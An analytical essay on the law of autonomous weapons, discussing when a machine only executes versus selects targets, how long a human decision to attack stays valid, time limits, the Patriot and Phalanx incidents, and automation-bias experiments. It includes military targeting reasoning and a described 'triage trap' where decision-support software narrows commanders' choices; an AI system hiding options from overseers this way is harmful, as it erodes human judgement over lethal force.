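There is a good case that they are. The commander chose to destroy those tanks for reasons that didn't depend on their distance from one another. A tank is still a military objective after it drives under a tree. The American definition requires a discrete group but does not require it to stay together. If scattering cancelled the order, any formation could escape by scattering, which tanks do anyway when they expect an air attack. An infantry company sent to destroy the same formation would pursue the tanks into the woods without asking for new orders, and nobody would think it had changed targets.

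The opposing argument is that the commander chose only "the tanks in that column", and the column no longer exists. Nobody recorded the markings of the ten individual tanks. A drone that finds a tank under a tree has to determine whether it came from the column, and it cannot do that with a profile that matches a model of tank. In practice, it would attack any tank of that model nearby. The Department of Defense expressly refuses to count a model of tank as a specific target group. The example of the infantry company does little to support the first argument, because its soldiers would look at each tank and decide whether to attack it, so people would still be selecting the targets.

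The second argument is stronger on the facts Tan gives, because nobody seems to have followed the tanks in the meantime. On the assumptions used earlier, the area they could have reached in 20 minutes would also contain about 45 tanks from other units. If the formation had ten tanks, a tank picked at random from that area would belong to it less than one time in five:

Share from the formation = 10 ÷ (10 + 45) ≈ 18%

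The answer changes if the aircraft keeps watching. Suppose it sees the formation break up two minutes before the drones arrive and then loses sight of the individual tanks. At 10 metres per second, each can have gone at most 1.2 kilometres, so they are all within an area of about 4.5 square kilometres. With one other tank per 10 square kilometres, that area would contain about 0.45 outsiders:

Share from the formation = 10 ÷ (10 + 0.45) ≈ 96%

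If the aircraft follows every tank to its hiding place and passes the positions to the drones, the drones would clearly be attacking ten acquired targets. In Sari's account of short-notice attacks, tracking a target keeps its earlier identification valid until the strike. Sari also cites Norway's military manual, which requires soldiers who lose sight of a person they intend to attack to identify that person again. The same rule would make sense for tanks whenever other vehicles could be mistaken for them.

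The swarm is therefore still executing the attack if the tanks merely scatter, but it is selecting targets if it loses track of them for too long, as with a single truck. Under the 2023 directive, a weapon that cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must end the attack or get further input from an operator (the 2012 version mentioned only the time). The swarm could therefore ask a person to choose among the tanks it found or, if jamming prevented that, give up and let some of them escape.

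If the commander approves the search in advance, by ordering an attack on the formation or, failing that, on any tank within five kilometres, the order is of the third kind, because a machine still selects the individual tanks. Calling them "the formation" would not change that. Such an order might well be lawful, especially in a desert without civilians.

### Two tests

These cases suggest two tests for whether a machine is only executing an attack. The first, which a commander can apply before triggering the attack, is whether the machine could attack something that the human never considered. A weapon that follows one tracked tank passes, and a weapon sent to find any tank in the valley fails, even if it hits the tank the commander had in mind. The test has to assume that the weapon works as designed, because any missile can go astray. "Considered" must mean that someone examined the object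 itself, or a group that included it. Otherwise a commander could claim to have considered every armoured vehicle in the world by thinking of the category.

Taken literally, the test gives an absurd result. Suppose the commander looks at an ambulance in the valley and rules it out, but the weapon attacks it anyway because it fits the profile. The commander did consider the ambulance, so the test must be whether the human considered and approved the object.

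Even then the test handles long lists badly. Suppose an officer examines 200 military lorries in a depot, approves an attack on any of them, and gives a machine one missile. The machine passes the test because it can attack only what the officer has approved. Yet the officer has decided almost nothing about which driver will die. One can defend this result, since the officer was willing to attack any of the lorries, but the test gives the same result for 200 lorries as for two.

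The second test is whether the human, if shown the object that the weapon hit, would recognise it as the one they chose. This catches a failure that the first test misses, when a tracker switches from the truck the operator chose to a similar one. It is close to the directive's idea of an "unintended engagement", which covers force against people or objects that the operator did not intend as targets. The test also separates recognising a target from being content with it. A commander who ordered an attack on any tank in the valley might be pleased with the tank the weapon hit, but could not recognise it as the one they chose, because they never chose a particular tank.

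Recognition is a poor guide to whether a human selected a target they never saw. A pilot may choose and fire at an aircraft 60 kilometres away that appears only as a track on a radar screen, but be unable to recognise it in a photograph of the wreck. An operator might also recognise the wrong tank, because tanks of the same model look alike. It would be better to check records, rather than the human's memory, for an unbroken track from the object the human approved to the object the weapon struck.

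A weapon should have to pass both tests. The first rules out a search that finds the right truck by luck, and the second detects an attack that shifted to the wrong one. A swarm could pass both if it received a separate track for each scattered tank, but if it had only the model of the tank, it would fail the first test before launch.

Neither test solves the problem of the hurried "Go". An operator who approves a suggestion after two seconds has still seen the tank and approved it, the weapon has attacked exactly that target, and the records will connect the tank to the wreck. If the vehicle was really an ambulance and the operator had no way to tell, the attack would still pass both tests.

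## How long a human's decision to attack stays valid

An attack can also pass both tests and still kill people the operator never saw. Suppose an operator marks an enemy lorry on an empty street and fires a missile that follows the lorry perfectly. If a family walks up to the lorry during the flight, the missile hits the right target, but the operator's judgement about harm to civilians is out of date. A decision to attack stays valid only while the facts that someone checked beforehand remain roughly true.

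### What can change before the strike

The target and civilians may move closer together after an operator approves an attack. A lorry that was alone on a road at the time of approval may be next to a school when the missile arrives.

An object can also stop being a lawful target without moving or changing its appearance. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and returns to purely civilian use before the strike. The British military manual, which Sari cites, similarly describes an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective once the unit deploys elsewhere.

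People's status can change even faster. The ICRC notes that a soldier may go from lawful target to protected person "within seconds" by surrendering or being wounded. To a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle may look much like one about to raise it. Even governments interpret some signals differently. Belgium and France treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk.

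Tanks, warships and military radars are more stable targets because their military character doesn't depend on how people are using them at the time. The ICRC therefore wants to restrict autonomous weapons to such objects. This would largely solve the problem of targets such as a bus, whose status can change with its use, but a tank's crew can still surrender or drive it into a village.

### From a bullet to a mine

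A human's decision to attack has to stay valid from the last moment when the human could reconsider until the strike. For a soldier holding the trigger of a computer-timed rifle, that is little more than the soldier's reaction time plus the bullet's flight time, which is about a quarter of a second over 200 metres. A guided missile that averages 200 metres per second takes 15 seconds to travel 3 kilometres, and if nobody can call it off, the decision has to stay valid for all 15 seconds.

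A loitering munition, which circles while it looks for a target, can take far longer. Sari cites a comparison between the Harpy, which can search for two and a half hours, and the American HARM, a missile that has a 15-second flight in which to find the radar a crew fired it at. The Harpy can search 600 times as long.

A mine stays armed until something sets it off, which may happen after the soldiers who laid it have left and the war has ended. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), which the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI wrote with the ICRC, says the gap between activating an autonomous weapon and its use of force can range from hours to months. As that gap grows, the user can foresee less about the strike.

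### How quickly an empty street stops being empty

Suppose an operator sees that nobody is near the lorry. Passers-by arrive at random, on average one every ten minutes. The chance that at least one has arrived after a given time is:

Chance of an arrival = 1 − e^(−rate × time)

Here e is about 2.718, and the rate is 0.1 arrivals per minute. The second term is the chance that nobody has arrived, which shrinks as the wait gets longer because every additional moment has to pass without an arrival.

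After 15 seconds: 1 − e^(−0.1 × 0.25) ≈ 2.5%

After 30 minutes: 1 − e^(−0.1 × 30) ≈ 95%

Applied to the weapons above, the formula gives:

| Weapon | Assumed delay | Chance that someone has arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Bullet over 200 metres | 0.25 seconds | 0.04% |
| Guided missile over 3 kilometres | 15 seconds | 2.5% |
| Loitering munition, short search | 30 minutes | 95% |
| Harpy, longest search | 2.5 hours | Almost 100% |
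| Mine | Days to years | Almost 100% |

The formula assumes that people arrive independently and at a steady rate. But streets fill when a school lets out and empty when shelling starts, and families arrive together. An explosion can also bring rescuers, so the rate may jump after the first shot. The formula doesn't cover surrender or a change in the target's use. It gives the chance that someone has arrived, not the chance that the strike will hurt them.

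The formula also ignores the fact that passers-by leave. If they stay near the lorry for two minutes on average, with some leaving sooner and others later, the expected number present is:

Expected number present = rate × average stay × (1 − e^(−time ÷ average stay))

This comes to about 0.02 people after 15 seconds and 0.2 after half an hour. The chance that at least one person is there at the moment of the strike is about 2.3 per cent after 15 seconds and 18 per cent after half an hour. The correction hardly matters for the short delay, but it reduces the risk for the long one by about four-fifths.

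It also shows when the operator's look at the street stops being useful. The risk rises to about 12 per cent after two minutes and 17 per cent after five, then levels off near 18 per cent, which is the risk on this street at any random moment. After five minutes, the operator therefore knows little more than someone who never looked. A decision that has to last longer must rely on something more durable than an observation, such as a fence that keeps civilians out.

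The first formula can also be solved for time to set a limit. If the operator accepts a 1 per cent chance that someone arrives, the decision stays valid for about six seconds on this street and about 14 minutes on a track that one person uses per day. A single limit for all attacks would therefore be far too long in some places or needlessly short in others.

### Must the target be verified before launch?

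The main legal positions on acquired targets are similar. Sari agrees with the ICRC that an operator who has already chosen a target must verify it before launching the weapon. The verification must also be recent. The Danish and Norwegian military manuals require staff to keep reassessing a target until the attack, even if it is on an approved list. When the ICRC drafted the rules in 1973, it proposed separate duties for the people who launch an attack because the planners' observations might have been partly wrong or the situation might have changed.

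The dispute concerns weapons that search for their own targets. In its 2026 position paper, the ICRC argues that humans must make the legal judgements, and can make them only before the weapon starts selecting targets by itself. On this view, commanders activating such a weapon must ensure that every strike it might carry out, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. They must allow for foreseeable changes and, where feasible, keep gathering information during the attack.

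Sari replies that nobody can fully verify a target before it has been found. Article 57 refers to "the objectives to be attacked", which Sari reads as the particular objects that the weapon will strike, not the class they belong to. On this reading, the duty to verify continues after launch until a person or machine has identified the actual target, and the machine does part of the verification. The people who planned the attack remain responsible for it.

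Sari also argues that if humans must complete the verification themselves, as the ICRC holds, and cannot do so before the weapon finds a target, then every weapon that selects its own targets is unlawful. Yet the ICRC wants to ban only some of these weapons and restrict the rest.

The ICRC could answer that a commander can sometimes verify all the possible targets together. Suppose a navy knows that the only submarines in a closed bay are enemy ones, and it releases a torpedo that will search there for ten minutes and attack only submarines. Any submarine it attacks will be a lawful target, although nobody knows in advance which one it will be. This answer works only where the commander knows what is in the area and nothing else can enter before the search ends. On a road with traffic, part of the verification has to wait until the weapon finds something, as Sari argues.

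The disagreement therefore matters most in busy places. The ICRC would keep autonomous weapons out of them, while Sari's reading could allow their use if the remaining checks were good enough. Someone or something would still have to weigh the harm to civilians after the weapon found its target. Sari considers three ways to do this. The weapon could send its sensor data to a human, which takes time and a working link. It could make the judgement itself, but Sari reports near-universal agreement that current AI cannot do this. Or it could break off whenever it detected a risk to civilians. This is the most cautious choice, but Sari expects it to make the weapon much less useful, and it protects only civilians the sensor can detect.

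Neither side specifies how long a correct judgement stays valid. Writing for SIPRI in 2021, Boulanin and colleagues left open how far in advance someone may assess an attack, when the user may assume that the assessment is still valid after activating the weapon, and whether the user must keep assessing the attack, or reassess it, once the weapon is active.

Boulanin and colleagues found that most governments would decide case by case how long a decision to attack stays valid, with a shorter time where the surroundings are less predictable or civilians are more likely to be present. In 2020 the chair of the Geneva talks summarised this as a requirement that human control be "reasonably temporally proximate" to the attack. Other states and experts infer from the duty of constant care that someone must assess the attack throughout. Their opponents reply that the law requires only what is feasible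 "at the time", but do not say whether this means when the user activates the weapon or when it reaches the target area.

The example of the street suggests a partial answer to all three questions. An assessment based on seeing that nobody is there lasts only until someone could plausibly have arrived, while one based on the character of a place, such as a fenced area or a remote stretch of sea, lasts until that character changes. If the weapon could remain active for longer than the assessment lasts, a human should have to look again.

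### Ways to limit the time

Making the operator hold the trigger sets the strictest limit, but only until the weapon fires. A planned release is better suited to an approval that lapses if the computer has not fired within, say, ten seconds. This needs only a clock, so jamming cannot defeat it. But the clock does not detect a child who appears four seconds after the approval, and an operator who must renew it every ten seconds may soon do so without looking.

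A cap on search time can limit how long a munition looks for a target after launch, including a target it has lost. The time limit should run from when a human last checked the target or the area. If a munition flies for 20 minutes and then searches for 30 seconds, it stays within a one-minute cap on the search, but the information behind the attack is more than 20 minutes old.

Self-destruction prevents a weapon that has found no target from remaining dangerous indefinitely. Where users cannot monitor a weapon and switch it off, the ICRC would require a mechanism that destroys it or makes it harmless, with a backup in case the first mechanism fails. Above a town, disarming the weapon may be safer than blowing it up. Neither mechanism prevents the human's decision from becoming outdated during the permitted period, since a munition that destroys itself after 30 minutes can still strike in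 the twenty-ninth.

Of these limits, only a way to abort lets a human respond to what changes after launch. Suppose an operator needs two seconds to notice a passer-by and send the command, and the missile needs another three to turn away. On a 15-second flight, the operator can respond to anyone who appears in the first ten seconds. The chance that someone arrives too late for the operator to react falls from 2.5 per cent to 0.8 per cent. Aborting requires a working link, a clear picture, an operator who is watching, and somewhere safe for the missile to go.

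The ICRC adds that such features alone do not satisfy the duty to take precautions. If it is feasible to use another weapon that would let a person intervene and so reduce the harm to civilians, the attacker may have to use it. SIPRI and the ICRC concluded in 2020 that human supervision seems necessary in all but the most static and predictable surroundings.

Time limits also have a military disadvantage. A Harpy is useful partly because it can wait for an enemy to switch on a radar. If the enemy knew that it would stop searching after ten minutes, the radar's crew could keep the radar off for that long and then turn it on. The attacker would not have destroyed the radar, although having it off for ten minutes may be enough for a short air raid.

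### One hour, 30 days or no figure at all

The current proposals for autonomous weapons would limit duration but give no figure. These include the ICRC's position paper and *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, its public appeal before the November 2026 treaty conference. The *Rolling Text* (2025), drafted by the CCW GGE LAWS expert group in Geneva, also lists duration among the things to restrict. SIPRI and the ICRC did not propose a figure in 2020 either.

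Treaties on mines, which the ICRC cites as precedents, do set specific time limits. The Hague Convention of 1907 on submarine mines forbids drifting contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. Under the 1996 protocol on landmines, at least 90 per cent of the anti-personnel mines that an army scatters from aircraft or artillery must destroy themselves within 30 days, and a backup must ensure that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days.

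These figures limit how long a mine may remain a danger, but the decision to lay it could already be unsound after 29 days, for example if a farmer has returned to the field. Most states later banned anti-personnel mines altogether because they considered such restrictions insufficient.

There is good reason not to set a single time limit for all autonomous weapons in a treaty, because six seconds may be right on one street and 14 minutes on a quiet track. But a rule that requires only "limited duration" would permit almost any finite period. A treaty could require commanders to record a maximum time for each attack and the facts that justify it. Investigators could then examine why a commander expected, for example, a market square to stay empty for half an hour.

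### When waiting may be fatal

The Phalanx gun, which entered service in 1980 and which more than 20 countries besides the United States have adopted, defends ships against missiles that may hit before a human decides to fire. Once a human switches on its automatic mode, perhaps hours before a missile appears, the gun can search for threats, evaluate and track them, and fire without further operator input.

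Suppose the ship's radar detects a missile 6 kilometres away, and the gun must open fire when the missile is 2 kilometres away. At 300 metres per second, the missile covers those 4 kilometres in about 13 seconds. At 900 metres per second, it takes about 4.4 seconds. An officer who needs five seconds to study the track and press a button has enough time at the lower speed but not at the higher one.

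Gubrud and Altmann propose that where a human could react in time, the machine should hold its fire until "imperative safety reasons compel an automatic response". Against the slower missile, the officer would have up to 13 seconds to decide before the gun fired automatically. They would allow automatic fire only against incoming projectiles, such as missiles and artillery shells. An accountable person would have to supervise the system and have as much time as possible to abort, and the system could never attack people on its own.

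This rule is sensible because it ties the machine's freedom to fire to the urgency of the danger. Boulanin and colleagues report that some states go further, arguing that a machine may take precautions better than a human when a fight moves at machine speed. That may be true against the faster missile, but it is a weak reason to exclude the officer when he or she has 13 seconds to spare.

The rule is harder to apply when the danger rises gradually. Suppose a ship has two interceptors, each with a 70 per cent chance of stopping a missile. If it fires one, checks the result and fires the second if needed ("shoot-look-shoot"), its chance of stopping the missile is 91 per cent. Waiting for the officer may leave time for only one shot, which reduces the chance to 70 per cent. The ship can still defend itself, so one could argue that safety does not yet compel the machine to fire, but the ship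 is more than three times as likely to be hit. Someone has to decide beforehand how much of this risk the crew should bear so that a human can make the decision.

A decision to switch on the Phalanx can stay valid for hours at sea because few things other than missiles fly fast and low towards a warship. But other objects can trigger it. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the Phalanx on the American frigate *Jarrett* fired at a cloud of metal strips that the battleship *Missouri* had released to confuse enemy missiles, and several rounds hit the *Missouri*.

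The Patriot, an American air defence missile system, made more serious errors in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. A British board of inquiry found that the system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and that the battery had received no reply to its identification signal. The crew had about one minute to decide, and fired believing they were defending themselves. The board thought the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing.

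Humans made the decision here, so a rule requiring a human decision would not have been enough. A rule requiring them to take as much time as they safely could might have saved the airmen. However, the crew's estimate of how long they could wait depended on how the system had labeled the approaching object. The wrong label made the Tornado look hostile and made waiting look dangerous. A safer design would calculate the deadline from the object's measured distance, speed and course, and show the crew how much time was left.

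On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system falsely reported an incoming ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre describes how an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, expecting to have another chance to decide whether to fire. The battery was in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready, so the order to prepare also triggered the attack.

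## The argument that machines should only execute attacks

The officer who told the Patriot crew to ready its launchers never decided to fire at the F/A-18. One remedy for such accidents would be to let machines carry out attacks but never choose what to attack. The argument for this limit has three premises:

1. A human must decide to use force against each particular target.
2. Machines can time, order and guide the shots without changing that decision.
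3. The line between these functions and target selection is clear enough to follow.

Under this argument, machines may time, order and guide shots but may not select targets. Gubrud and Altmann take a similar position. They want a universal norm requiring "a human decision for each single use of violent force", except in urgent defence, but they would accept semi-autonomous weapons under strict conditions.

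The human duty to decide on each target is enough to forbid letting machines select targets. But if machine timing and guidance also changed the human's decision, the ban would extend to homing missiles and computer-timed rifles. The ban would also be impossible to apply if nobody could tell execution from selection.

### Why a person should choose each target

The Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* cites Article 57 as one of the few clear signs that a responsible human being is expected under the law of war. But a commander who launches a Harpy also plans an attack, so the article does not settle whether a human must decide to attack each radar.

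*The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare* (Lieblich and Benvenisti, 2016) makes a stronger legal argument. It treats modern warfare as states exercising executive power against individuals, so the basic rules of administrative law should apply, chiefly the duty to exercise proper discretion. Lieblich and Benvenisti take this approach because they are dissatisfied with the debate between those who would judge autonomous weapons by their results and those who would forbid them whatever the results.

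In civilian government, this duty generally stops officials from applying a rule so rigidly that they never consider individual cases. English courts, for example, let a ministry adopt a general policy on grants provided it will listen to an applicant with something new to say. By analogy, a commander may adopt a policy of attacking enemy transport, but someone should be able to notice that a particular bus no longer carries soldiers. A weapon that attacks whatever matches its target profile applies the policy without anyone in a position to notice such a change.

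The analogy is weaker for enemy soldiers. The law lets an army attack them because they are combatants, without weighing each one's circumstances as an official would weigh an application. Discretion matters most when the lawfulness of an attack depends on particular facts, such as a wound, a surrender or a family nearby. The argument therefore supports human choice strongly in a town, but much less in a closed bay that contains only enemy submarines.

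The moral argument concerns the dignity of the person under attack. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) objects to weapons that select people by data such as weight, heat or sound, because killing on that basis dehumanises violence. It could also discriminate, if the data or the algorithm correlated with race, age or gender. Killing someone with an artillery shell is no more respectful of their dignity, but it does follow from a person's decision to shell that trench, and no one has decided anything about a person whom a sensor selects.

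Dignity is no reason to object when a machine selects an incoming missile or an unmanned radar as a target. The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly but only restrict most of the others, so it does not fully accept the first premise.

The third argument is that an officer who lets a machine select targets is accountable for a policy rather than for a particular killing. If an officer chose a lorry, investigators can ask what the officer saw and why the lorry seemed to be a lawful target. If the officer only released a weapon that searches for lorries, investigators can ask why it seemed safe to release it there, but no human can explain why it struck the lorry it did.

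Taken literally, the first premise would also rule out much ordinary warfare. A gun crew that shells a wood where enemy troops are hiding does not choose each soldier as a target. The premise can allow this only if "particular target" includes a particular place that someone has examined. But the crew may know less about who is in the wood than a Harpy's designers know about the radars in its library, so the premise cannot depend on humans always having better information. Its defenders must hold that it matters who decides where to use force, even when a machine would decide just as well.

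### Judgement exercised before launch

Horowitz agrees that a human must exercise judgement, but not that the human must do so for each target. The US directive requires "appropriate levels" of human judgement over the use of force. It does not require a human in the loop, and Horowitz says its drafters left those words out on purpose. In this view, someone must make an informed decision beforehand and remain accountable. Horowitz argues that the term "loop" wrongly implies constant supervision, which even ordinary guided missiles do not have.

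Horowitz applies this to a future version of the US Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets that fly alongside a human pilot. After passing the Pentagon's tests, they could receive an order to attack enemy bombers, then identify the bombers and fire by themselves. The commander who sent them would be responsible. Horowitz thinks an autonomous tank would be much harder to justify, because it would meet more varied situations and targets, and judgement exercised beforehand is easier to rely on when the battlefield is "cleaner".

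This view has a practical advantage. Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* argues that late human overrides are the least trustworthy way to correct an algorithm's errors in combat, because time is short and information is incomplete. Engineers who test a seeker for months can find faults that a pilot would miss in five seconds. This is a reason to add careful design to human choice of targets, but it justifies replacing that choice only if the human adds nothing.

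Judgement at the design stage deals in rates. Suppose tests show that a weapon attacks the wrong kind of object 1 per cent of the time, and an air force approves 500 attacks:

Expected wrong attacks = 500 × 0.01 = 5

Chance of at least one = 1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99%

The officials have knowingly accepted about five mistakes, but nobody has looked at any of the five objects. If human pilots would have made 15 mistakes, insisting on human choice would lead to ten more wrongful attacks. Someone who values human choice only because it prevents mistakes should then prefer the machine. But someone who thinks, as Gubrud and Altmann do, that people have a right not to be killed on a machine's decision could still insist on the pilots, however accurate the machine became.

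American policy has made one exception to the rule that human judgement at deployment is enough. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Horowitz defends the exception by pointing to nuclear weapons' unique destructive power. This is reasonable, but it implies that earlier approval is not enough when a mistake would be sufficiently grave. People who could be killed by a smaller mistake, such as a family whose car is misidentified as a target, might set that threshold much lower.

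Judgement at deployment may be enough in the closed bay, but it is a poor substitute for human choice on a busy road. So the first premise is convincing for attacks on people and attacks in places with civilians, but not for all attacks.

### When execution leaves the decision alone

A machine can handle timing, ordering and guidance without changing the human's decision when a soldier aims a rifle at a drone over an empty field. It can change that decision when it chooses when to fire past a hostage, does not attack a target the operator meant to attack, or searches again for a lost truck among similar ones. The second premise therefore holds only if the danger to bystanders stays the same, the operator would accept any allocation, the machine never loses track of the target, and the operator's information is still current.

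Whether these conditions are met depends on the surroundings as much as on the machine. The same tracking software may meet them in a desert but not in a car park, so one approval cannot cover every use.

A single attack may also combine several functions. Suppose a computer waits for a good shot, redistributes the missiles, tracks through smoke and fires again after a miss. If each step has an independent 2 per cent chance of departing from what the operator decided:

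Chance of at least one departure = 1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 7.8%

An engineer who tested each function separately might accept all four and not notice that the attack as a whole departs from the order about one time in thirteen. The conditions should therefore apply to the whole attack.

### A line across a continuum

If execution and selection differ only in degree, a rule based on the difference may seem arbitrary. A missile that searches for eight seconds is hardly different from one that searches for nine. Some definitions are also too broad to be useful as the basis for a prohibition. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) points out that an expansive definition of autonomous weapons includes anti-radiation missiles, some anti-armour weapons and many self-guided munitions. Armies have used such weapons for decades and are unlikely to give them all up.

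But the law often sets workable limits on a continuum. A driver at 51 kilometres per hour is barely more dangerous than one at 49, yet a limit of 50 works well enough because drivers and police can both measure speed. The limit is too strict on an empty road and too lenient in fog, but people accept these errors because letting every driver judge what is safe would be worse.

Human Rights Watch uses a closer example, from weapons law, as a model. The Mine Ban Treaty prohibits anti-personnel mines that explode because a person steps on them or comes near. It does not cover mines that a soldier watches and detonates by remote control. Under the treaty, a soldier may use a hand switch to set off a Claymore, a mine that fires steel balls in one direction, but may not attach it to a tripwire. States have been able to follow this rule even though the two uses involve almost identical equipment.

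The line for mines is unusually easy to apply because it depends on who sets off the explosion. A person always launches a homing weapon, and the dispute is about what happens next. The word "selection" is too vague to settle such cases by itself. A rule would need measurable criteria, such as whether the operator marked one object, how many seconds the weapon may search after losing that object, and how far it may look.

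Such limits would sometimes produce the wrong result, which is a good reason to make them stricter near traffic but not to abandon them. The third premise is therefore defensible for a rule with measurable terms, but not for one that simply bans "target selection".

### How often people accept a machine's mistake

Even if all three premises are true, the limit could be worthless if people approve whatever a machine suggests. Experiments have found that people sometimes rely too much on automated advice, which researchers call automation bias. They have also found the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

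The most alarming results come from *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Volunteers saw eight pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a symbol for civilian allies. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the volunteers had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. The volunteers could then change their answer and decide whether to fire a missile.

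The 135 people in the first experiment reversed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time when the robot disagreed. The 423 people in the second did so 67.3 per cent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 65 to 41 per cent. They did this even though the robot had told them it could make mistakes.

Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task was not a model of military targeting. The symbol had disappeared, so the volunteers could not check who was right, and nobody told them afterwards. Their initial confidence averaged about 55 out of 100. In that position, it was not foolish to defer to a partner that might have a better memory. The experiment gives a good idea of what happens when operators have only a doubtful memory to compare with the machine's label.

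In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested people who could check the advice they were given. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

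In the easier rounds, where participants could compare the aircraft with a guide, cadets had an estimated 8.3 per cent chance of switching to the AI's answer when it was wrong, compared with 18.2 per cent for civilians. Military training may explain the difference, but the experiment cannot establish this. The civilians took part in 2022, three years before the cadets. The cadets also knew more about AI, although the estimates adjust for that.

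In both experiments, people committed to an answer before the machine gave its own. An operator who first sees a tank with a box already drawn around it has no earlier answer to defend, and might accept a wrong suggestion more often than the cadets did. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they receive the machine's recommendation. A weapon's designers could require this whenever the operator has time.

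*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports a 2024 Australian experiment in which 81 trainee officers controlled a simulated remote gun. Each watched 12 clips, about 20 seconds long, of a person approaching friendly soldiers. Some clips had correct AI-style labels, some had wrong ones and some had none. The labels made no statistically significant difference to whether the trainees shot correctly.

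Dobos and colleagues had warned the trainees that the labels could be wrong, which may have led them to ignore the labels. The experiment, with only 81 people, may also have been too small to detect a moderate effect. The trainees' own judgement was unreliable too. They did much worse when the person in one set of clips carried a camera instead of a rifle. If the published estimates are ordinary logistic coefficients, the chance of a correct decision in the sharper footage fell from about 93 to 29 per cent.

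The largest military experiment, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system, according to the abstract reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026). Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system. The gap was largest when many civilians might die, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

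This is good evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically trust a machine more than a colleague. It compares approval rates for two sources of information, so it doesn't show how often soldiers would catch a wrong suggestion. More detail might have improved their judgement or only made the machine's suggestions more persuasive.

Research outside the military suggests that experts are less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, while all four of the others tested experts on work they actually did. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which tested AI advice in pathology, found that time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent but seemed to make its effects worse.

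Early reports from Gaza suggested that Israeli officers had only seconds to approve targets proposed by Lavender, a system that searches databases of suspected combatants. Kahn and colleagues think these reports were probably wrong and put more weight on the confidence levels that commanders had agreed to accept. If they are right, commanders made an important decision before Lavender proposed any target, and checking each approval afterwards would not have revealed it.

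The rate at which people approve a machine's mistakes varies across the experiments. People with their own evidence seem to resist wrong advice much better than those without it. This supports part of Gubrud and Altmann's demand that commanders be able to judge without relying on machine recognition.

However, applying their demand strictly would also deprive commanders of correct machine assessments. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew relied on their own judgement instead. Commanders should stop when a machine warns that a target may be civilian, even if they have evidence of their own.

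### Choices that disappear before the trigger

Even an operator who studies every suggestion may have little left to choose. War on the Rocks (2026) describes a "triage trap", in which software filters out the other targets and shows the commander only one "best" target. If the software has removed a better target with no civilians nearby, the commander will not find it by carefully studying the one that remains. The experiments with aircraft and video clips could not detect this problem because they presented each case separately.

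An AI system can also find targets faster than a commander can properly judge them. Shereshevsky imagines people finding 100 lawful targets in a year while an AI system finds 50 a day. At ten minutes each, a commander would need more than eight hours a day to examine those 50. The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes a commander with 90 seconds to judge a recommendation that nobody can fully audit. At 90 seconds each, the 50 targets would take 75 minutes.

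Shereshevsky's deeper worry is about correct target suggestions. The law permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and armies have often held back partly because they couldn't find or strike every one. With thousands more targets available, an army could cause far more destruction even if a human carefully approved each attack and every attack was lawful. Shereshevsky's argument is theoretical, not an experimental finding, and armies in bitter urban wars may not show restraint even without these suggestions.

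A rule about what machines do after a human triggers an attack would not address this. Rosen and Anderson-Samways criticise the US directive for a similar gap in *AI Decision Support Systems*, since it governs weapons but not software that recommends targets. The first premise requires a human decision but sets no standard for how software prepares it. An execution-only limit therefore needs a second rule on what the operator must be able to see and how long they have to consider it.

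### The cost of waiting for a human

Horowitz thinks autonomous weapons are increasingly critical because the United States may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. If the enemy jams every link, a weapon that must wait for a human to choose its target may never attack.

Much of this need falls within the proposed limit. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* reports that full autonomy remains rare in Ukraine. Armies there mostly use autonomy to navigate through jamming, avoid collisions and guide a weapon over the last stretch of its flight, rather than to select targets. A drone can do all three after a human has marked a tank as the target.

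The real cost comes when the target appears only after the link has gone. Suppose a drone finds a mobile missile launcher 20 kilometres inside a jammed area. To show the launcher to a human, it has to fly out of the area and back at 50 metres per second:

Time = 2 × 20,000 m ÷ 50 m/s = 800 s ≈ 13 minutes

The launcher may have fired and left by then. An army that accepts the limit would miss this chance to attack, and might lose a city that the launcher was aiming at. Better reconnaissance or relay drones could reduce such losses but not eliminate them.

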